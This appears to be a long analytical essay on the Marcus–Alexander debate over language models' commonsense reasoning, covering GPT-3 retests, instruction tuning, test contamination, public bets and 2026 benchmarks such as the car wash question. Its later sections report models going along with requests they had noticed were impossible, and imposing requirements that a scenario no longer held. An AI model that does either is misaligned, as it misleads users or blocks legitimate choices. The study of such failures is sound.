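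Davis and Marcus also graded strictly, failing a completion for one clear error of content even if the rest was right. Longer completions therefore had more chances to fail. If each sentence had an independent 10 percent chance of containing an error, a one-sentence completion would pass 90 percent of the time and a five-sentence one only 59 percent. In one story, Tessa wants a dog and meets Grace, who has to give hers up because Katie is allergic. GPT-3 had Tessa adopt the dog, which is the inference the prompt was testing, but then added that the dog and Katie had been best friends ever since. Davis and Marcus wrote that it had been "doing great" until then, and graded it a failure. In another, a diner with no spoon for the soup asks the waiter for one, and the completion failed because it also suggested a fork. Strict grading is reasonable for testing whether everything a system writes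 can be trusted, but it measures change poorly because a minor error, such as suggesting a fork for soup, receives the same mark as a serious one, such as having someone die from drinking grape juice.

The four versions of the juice story differ only in the ingredient. In 2020, at temperature 0, the story ended in disaster whatever was in the glass. In the June 2022 runs the ending mostly depends on the ingredient, as it should, although each result is a single random completion. With bleach, the drinker tastes it, spits it out and pours the rest away, and the completion lists the symptoms of swallowing more. With lubricant the drinker gags, and with grape juice the drink is probably fine. Only the suntan lotion completion is wrong. In it, the lotion has no effect except perhaps on someone with an allergy.

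### Whether the newer model was bigger

In *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, Alexander described the model he used as a "bigger version of GPT-3", but OpenAI published nothing showing that it was bigger. He did not name the model, but it was very probably text-davinci-002, the one Davis and Marcus used, because his lawyer completion is very close to theirs. That model belonged to a line that OpenAI had instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to answer requests instead of merely continuing text.

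*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the first models in that line. Contractors wrote good answers to users' prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors also ranked alternative answers, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings. They then adjusted GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly. InstructGPT came in three sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3. Contractors preferred answers from the smallest, with 1.3 billion, to those from the full-sized original. The improvement clearly did not come from size, though contractors' preferences are not a direct measure of common sense.

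The model in the retests, text-davinci-002, differed somewhat from the one in the paper. A developer commenting on OpenAI's *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities* asked whether it still had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI replied without giving a number, mentioning only additional training data from as late as June 2021. The company later placed the model in its GPT-3.5 series, which AIwire (2022) reported was trained on a mixture of text and computer code. The tuning was also simpler. According to an OpenAI description cited by a reader of the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the model learned by imitating human-written answers and the model-written answers that contractors had rated highest, without the ranking-based adjustment.

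OpenAI had therefore changed the data and the kind of training, and may also have changed the model's size. The retests can't separate the effects of these changes, so they are not evidence about size in particular. They are relevant only to the broader scaling hypothesis, which also covers data and computing power, and OpenAI did not disclose how much of either it had added.

Some of the new completions look like direct results of the tuning. When the prompt ended "Where are my clothes?", the old GPT-3 continued in the speaker's voice with "I have a lot of clothes." The newer one replied to the speaker. A tendency to answer questions is enough to produce that reply, without any better understanding of dry cleaning. The same tendency explains why the lawyer's story turns into advice.

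OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggested that instruction tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2 percent of the computing power and data of the original training. If that also holds for text-davinci-002, GPT-3 already had some of the knowledge it seemed to lack in 2020, and the prompts had failed to bring it out. But Ouyang and colleagues found that tuning could also lower scores on standard tests, including HellaSwag, in which a model picks the sensible ending to a description of an everyday scene. They could greatly reduce these losses by mixing in some of the original kind of training.

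### How people answered the same questions

Neither retest included a human baseline, although the 2020 argument depended on what a sensible person would write. Alexander offered a very small one in his next post, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, reporting that a five-year-old answered "the same questions" and got 73 percent, against GPT-3's 63. He gave no further details, but the figures fit the fifteen prompts of his two retests. GPT-3's 4.5 out of six and 5 out of nine make 9.5 out of 15, or 63 percent, and 11 out of 15 is 73 percent. If he calculated them that way, the child was a question and a half ahead, and GPT-3 would have outscored the child if he had counted its two doubtful answers as correct. A five-year-old may also not know what hydrochloric acid is or which language people speak in Mykonos.

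Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of language models, collected answers from adults for *Humans vs. Gary Marcus vs. Slate Star Codex*. (Slate Star Codex was Alexander's earlier blog.) Chen wrote that 15 of the company's workers had answered each of five prompts, but the post lists 15 completions for the lawyer prompt, ten for the keys prompt and five for each of three prompts about languages. It doesn't include the instructions the workers received. It also attributes some of Alexander's completions and marks to Marcus.

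Chen counted seven people who put the lawyer in pants, six who chose the bathing suit and two who avoided the choice, and declared GPT-3 the winner. In one of the six bathing suit answers, the lawyer postpones the hearing and goes swimming, so only five have the lawyer wear it to court. That is still a third of all the answers, far more than Marcus and Davis's comment that no real lawyer would consider it would suggest, and it supports the complaint that the prompt steers towards swimwear. But most of the people who chose the bathing suit were clearly joking. One hopes to distract the jury from the evidence, another expects to end up on a celebrity gossip site, and a third hopes the judge won't find the lawyer in contempt. In GPT-3's 2020 completion, the bailiff simply escorts the lawyer in, with no sign that the outfit is odd.

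The other prompts give similarly mixed support. Of the five people who completed the Trenton sentence, two named English, one named Spanish and Greek, and two joked about local speech. That fits Alexander's view that a plain claim to speak English is an odd thing to write, but it gives little reason to think Spanish is the natural answer. Half of the ten people who completed the sentence about the keys put them somewhere other than the pub. Only one person had the keys back, and explained having gone to fetch them, a step GPT-3 left out when it put them in the purse.

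### Repaired examples and remaining kinds of failure

Alexander used the retests to describe a repeating cycle. Someone shows that a new model fails at trivial tasks and argues that those tasks need true intelligence. A bigger model then does them, and the critics find slightly less trivial tasks. This is a fair warning against treating any particular failure as a permanent limit. But he overstated the pattern when he wrote that each of Marcus's examples "gets corrected within a year or two", because he had himself marked the answers about the present for Jack, the keys and the water bottle as still wrong.

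Marcus replied that the examples had never been the point. He argued that specific strings of text get fixed while general kinds of failure remain, such as failures in physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects. The retests illustrate this. GPT-3 correctly added one trophy to two in Alexander's retest, but in Davis and Marcus's it answered that starting with 15 trophies, selling five and adding one leaves 16. Marcus also cited a test that Davis ran after people found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's scores on some reasoning tests. Davis added the phrase to a question about when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and GPT-3 answered nine months, reasoning that a new cow takes that long to be born.

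A model that now answers a previously failed example correctly does not necessarily have the ability the example was meant to test. But Marcus's standard is so demanding that it can hide real progress. By that standard, a model that erred once in a thousand tries would still fail at physical reasoning, and a determined critic would still find the error. Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly, yet wrote that there had been "zero qualitative change". He meant that the models still had no cognitive model of the world, an internal representation of how things are and what causes what. Error counts alone can't settle whether they have one.

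In his second post, Alexander asked why the gains should ever stop. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion, while the human brain might have the equivalent of 100 trillion, a figure he called "irresponsible". If the smaller model got 20 percent of all reasoning problems right and the larger one 40 percent, he saw no reason why some later model should not reach 100. He was right that improvement from one model to the next doesn't reveal a ceiling, though it doesn't rule one out either. The rate of improvement also matters. If every hundredfold increase in size added 20 points, as in his invented example, a model with 100 trillion parameters would score 70 percent, and reaching 100 percent would take a model a thousand times larger than that.

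Alexander's deeper disagreement with Marcus was about what a world model is. He suggested that people have only an approximate one, because the brain learns to predict patterns, then patterns among those patterns, until the upper layers begin to resemble logic. He argued that young children, dreamers and distracted adults all make mistakes like GPT-3's, and nobody concludes that they lack a part of the brain. He also cited interviews by the Soviet psychologist Luria with Uzbek peasants. One man was told that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow. He declined to say what color the bears there were because he had never seen them.

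This makes it plausible that a world model could grow out of pattern-matching, and Alexander claimed little more, putting his own belief at about 50-50. The comparison with Luria's interviews is weak, though, because the man refused to draw a conclusion about a place he didn't know, whereas GPT-3 confidently produced a story in which someone died from drinking grape juice. Marcus objected in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that human weaknesses are a poor standard anyway. People are bad at arithmetic, but a machine's arithmetic errors wouldn't show that it had general intelligence.

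Marcus also protested that Alexander had made him say GPT's failures "prove" that purely statistical AI is a dead end, when he considered them "evidence (not proof)". In *Open Thread 228*, Alexander changed the word and ended his side of the exchange, which had by then also produced a set of forecasts. The correction is fair, but it doesn't settle how strong the evidence is. Early, relatively small models would make silly mistakes whether scaling was a dead end or worked but had not yet gone far enough, so the failures do little to favor either view.

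BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models whose paper had 442 authors, gave Marcus better evidence than the retests because it tracked how performance changed with model size across many tasks. It found that some abilities improved with scale while others did not. Marcus quoted its conclusion that progress would require "new approaches, rather than scale alone". He was willing to call a system a new approach if it used a language model as one component among others, such as a memory that stored explicit statements and could retrieve and compare them. The model in the retests had no such memory, as far as OpenAI disclosed, but it was not simply a larger GPT-3 either. OpenAI had used instruction tuning to change what the model was trained to do, a possibility that people arguing about size and symbols had largely overlooked.

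## GPT-4 and after: retests, contamination and forecasts

By the end of June 2022, Marcus and Alexander had both put predictions in writing. Marcus offered Alexander a bet on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He predicted that if he and Davis got unrestricted access, and if the model had basically the same architecture as GPT-3 with more data, they would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. He allowed that there might be "fewer absolute howlers per attempt". Alexander refused the bet because he expected Marcus to win. A win would have shown little, since a person who tries 500 prompts in a day will find about 25 failures in a model that is right 95 percent of the time.

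In published forecasts, Alexander gave a 97 percent chance that before 2030 someone would produce a language model that Marcus would admit was significantly better than the best of 2022. He gave a 66 percent chance to one that made few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning and could, for example, beat a ten-year-old.

His other forecasts concerned artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. He thought it 90 percent likely to descend in some important way from the methods behind GPT-3, and 66 percent likely to do so without a major addition of the hand-built symbolic systems Marcus favored. That leaves 24 percent for a descendant with such an addition, which is close to what Marcus was recommending, so the two disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests.

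### Fifteen prompts for GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. A LessWrong user soon gave it 15 prompts from Alexander's post and judged all 15 answers correct. The prompts included the six from the magazine, on which Alexander had given the previous model 4.5 out of six.

The user had first told GPT-4 to complete each prompt in 50 words or less, adding that short answers were better. This was to save time, but it probably helped the score, since a short completion has fewer chances to go wrong. Fifteen correct answers are also a small sample. A model that failed 18 percent of such prompts would still get all 15 right about one time in twenty (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05).

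The more serious objection was contamination, meaning that the test questions, or discussions of them, were in the training data. The magazine prompts had been public for two and a half years. One reader strongly suspected that OpenAI had included them deliberately. Marcus had mentioned the possibility in 2022, but nobody outside OpenAI could check because the company kept its training data secret.

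If GPT-4 had only read about the prompts on the web, this might not have helped. The pages that quoted them mostly showed the wrong completions, so a model that copied them would have learned that the juice drinker dies. Another reader pointed out that learning the right answers from such pages would take more intelligence than the "cutting and pasting" Marcus and Davis had described. That is a fair point, but their article also explained how to get a table through a doorway and why the juice was harmless, so a model that could connect these explanations with the prompts could have found the right answers there.

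Deliberate correction would have been much more effective. OpenAI already paid contractors to write good answers to users' prompts, and Alexander, Davis and Marcus had all run these prompts on its models. Training on a contractor's answer could have corrected the model's response to one prompt without improving its responses to similar ones. There is no evidence that this happened.

The LessWrong user tried reworded versions of a couple of the examples, and GPT-4 did just as well. The user also asked GPT-4 which examples Marcus had used, and it didn't seem to name real ones. That second check is weak evidence against contamination, because training on a text can change a model's answers without enabling it to recite the text. The rewordings are better evidence, but there were very few of them.

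A clean test would use new prompts of the same kinds, kept private until the models had answered, with grading rules fixed beforehand and many runs of each prompt. Nobody appears to have done this, or to have published a systematic rerun of the full 2020 list since Davis and Marcus's own in June 2022, so evidence about how current models would do on that list is indirect.

### Marcus's answer and the image bet

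That March, Marcus wrote in *GPT-4’s successes, and GPT-4’s failures* that "GPT-4 is amazing, and GPT-4 is a failure." He called it clearly better than GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but in degree, not in kind. That admission seems enough to settle Alexander's 97 percent forecast, nine months after he made it.

Marcus also complained that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's size, architecture or training data. His own bet was conditional on GPT-4 being essentially GPT-3 with more data, which nobody could have checked without those details. He added that there was no way to predict which problems GPT-4 would get right, much as he and Davis had said in 2020 about rewording prompts.

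Marcus's critics replied that he often tested the wrong model. In early 2025 he reported mistakes in tables of American states that the free version of ChatGPT had made for him. One critic gave the same requests to o1, which OpenAI had trained further to work through a problem before answering, and found none of the mistakes. This is a good reason to name the model when reporting a failure. The result also complicates the scaling argument, because o1's advantage came largely from a new kind of training.

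Under a 2022 bet with Vitor, Alexander would win $100 if, by June 2025, the best image generator could get three of five prompts exactly right, with ten tries at each. One prompt was for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Alexander claimed victory after three months, but Edwin Chen's evaluators at Surge AI credited him with only one of the five prompts, and with only two in January 2024. On June 1, 2025, GPT-4o got all five on the first try, and the agreed judge, the writer Gwern, ruled for Alexander. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander argued that better pattern-matching had once again done what people said required real understanding.

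In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result but denied that it showed mastery of compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. He had asked GPT-4o to draw a stage with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Marcus argued that a system is far from robust if it succeeds on publicly discussed prompts but does worse on new ones, and he cited contamination as one reason to distrust the old prompts.

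But his new prompt was also much harder than the old ones, so the failure could have come from its difficulty rather than its novelty. A fair test would use new prompts about as hard as the old ones. Alexander replied in *Open Thread 390* that GPT-4o succeeded on those, though he cited only one example. He had also published a prompt of his own that failed, an elaborate scene with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven. The two men agreed on nearly all the facts but disagreed over whether to call this mastery. Vitor conceded, but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms and announced results without consulting him. Alexander apologized.

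### The car wash question

The most widely shared everyday-reasoning failure of these years involved a question about washing a car. In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 meters away, then asked whether to walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all said to walk, which would leave the car at home.

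The mistake resembles the one in the grape juice story. People usually advise walking when the distance is short, and a story about a drinker who can't smell usually involves an accident. In both cases, the familiar pattern outweighed a fact the prompt didn't state.

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the question to each model through Opper, which sells access to many models through one service. On a single run, 42 of the 53 wrongly said to walk. Over ten runs each, only five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and 33 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were never right. As a human baseline, the polling company Rapidata gave the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5 percent chose to drive.

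Some of the correct answers were accidental. Perplexity's Sonar model chose driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In all ten later runs it gave the same argument but chose walking.

### Tests that change one fact

Li, Zhang and colleagues built a whole benchmark around this problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model might say "drive" because it understands that the car must be there, or merely because driving seems the safer answer. To separate the two, they wrote 100 pairs of situations that differ by a few words at most. In one pair a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can carry. They then measured

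S = p(A) − p(R),

where p(A) is how often the model takes the hidden requirement into account when it applies, and p(R) is how often it acts as if the requirement applied after the edit has removed it. A model that always makes the same choice scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

| | Requirement applies, p(A) | Requirement removed, p(R) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
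| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but in 18 percent of trials it imposed one that didn't exist. The human figures make people look somewhat more accurate than they are, because Li and colleagues kept only the pairs on which their raters largely agreed.

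The same formula applies to the juice story if disaster counts as the cautious ending. In 2020, at temperature 0, GPT-3 wrote a disaster for all three harmful liquids and for grape juice, so S was 1 − 1 = 0. In June 2022, text-davinci-002 wrote a bad outcome for two of the three harmful liquids and none for grape juice, so S was about 0.67. Four completions per model are too few to measure the change reliably, but S illustrates the progress better than a count of right answers does.

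Li and colleagues also examined seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, which let them see the probabilities that Marcus and Davis lacked for GPT-3. They compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" at 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. The preference for walking should fall with distance for a trip to a coffee shop, but distance shouldn't matter for a trip to wash the car. In all seven models, the curves for the two trips had nearly the same shape, with the car wash curve lower. The need for the car reduced the models' preference for walking but didn't override the effect of distance.

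This gives some support to Marcus and Davis's view that such systems follow associations where a person would see a requirement. But none of the seven models was among the strongest of 2026, and outsiders can't run the same test on models that return only text.

### How the best models do now

Scores on commonsense tests in 2026 depend heavily on how the testers chose the questions. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out but include many numbers a model could calculate with. Some involve carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, spotting the problem and declining in 54.8 percent of cases, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5 percent. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30 percent.

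Wu and colleagues kept requests that a strong model had already failed, so these figures, like Marcus and Davis's totals, don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. They also graded strictly, counting as failures the 13.5 percent of cases in which Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the problem but went along with the request anyway. When they asked about the underlying fact in cases of this kind without the distracting task, the models often answered correctly. This is not very surprising, since the models had already noticed the problem once.

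The newest models do much better on questions that nobody chose to make them fail. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks. Nine people averaged 83.7 percent on it. In November 2025 the best model on its leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had 76.4 percent. By September 8, 2026, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5. SimpleBench's makers have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model tested. The nine people answered 25 questions each, so the standard error of their average is at least 2.5 points, and the best models are level with them, perhaps slightly ahead.

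Marcus's complaint was about reliability, which average scores don't measure. Google DeepMind tried to measure it in November 2026. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 easy questions in groups of four close variants, some with pictures. The top five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across a group, their average fell to 85.8 percent. The best model scored 92.4 percent, and Faisal (2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

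Occasional mistakes would produce most of that drop, since a model with a 97 percent chance of success on each of four independent tries succeeds on all four only 89 percent of the time. Across all 18 models, 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misperceiving images, an error GPT-3 could not make because it accepted only text.

### The forecasts still open

Alexander's 66 percent forecast has three years left. A model that matches adults on SimpleBench would very probably beat a ten-year-old on written questions, though nobody seems to have tested this. Whether the best models make "few or no" embarrassing errors depends on who chooses the questions, and Alexander didn't specify who would.

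In December 2024 Marcus moved to a broader contest, betting Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would not manage eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he does. Two of the tasks are close to the concerns of the 2020 tests. One is following a new film well enough to know when to laugh, and the other is explaining the characters' motives in a new novel. Davis framed another task, translating published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Four of the ten, such as making Nobel-caliber discoveries, are beyond nearly everyone, so Brundage would lose even if AI could do the other six.

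Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, marked him correct. In his 2025 reply to Alexander, he made a prediction closer to his 2022 offer, that people would still easily find clear failures of compositionality at the end of 2027. He attributed this to "limitations inherent in LLMs".

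By November 2026, Marcus was writing mainly about money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), he still calls language models unreliable and connects this with the poor returns companies report from using them. He grants that there is an argument that things are improving, but doubts they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars invested.
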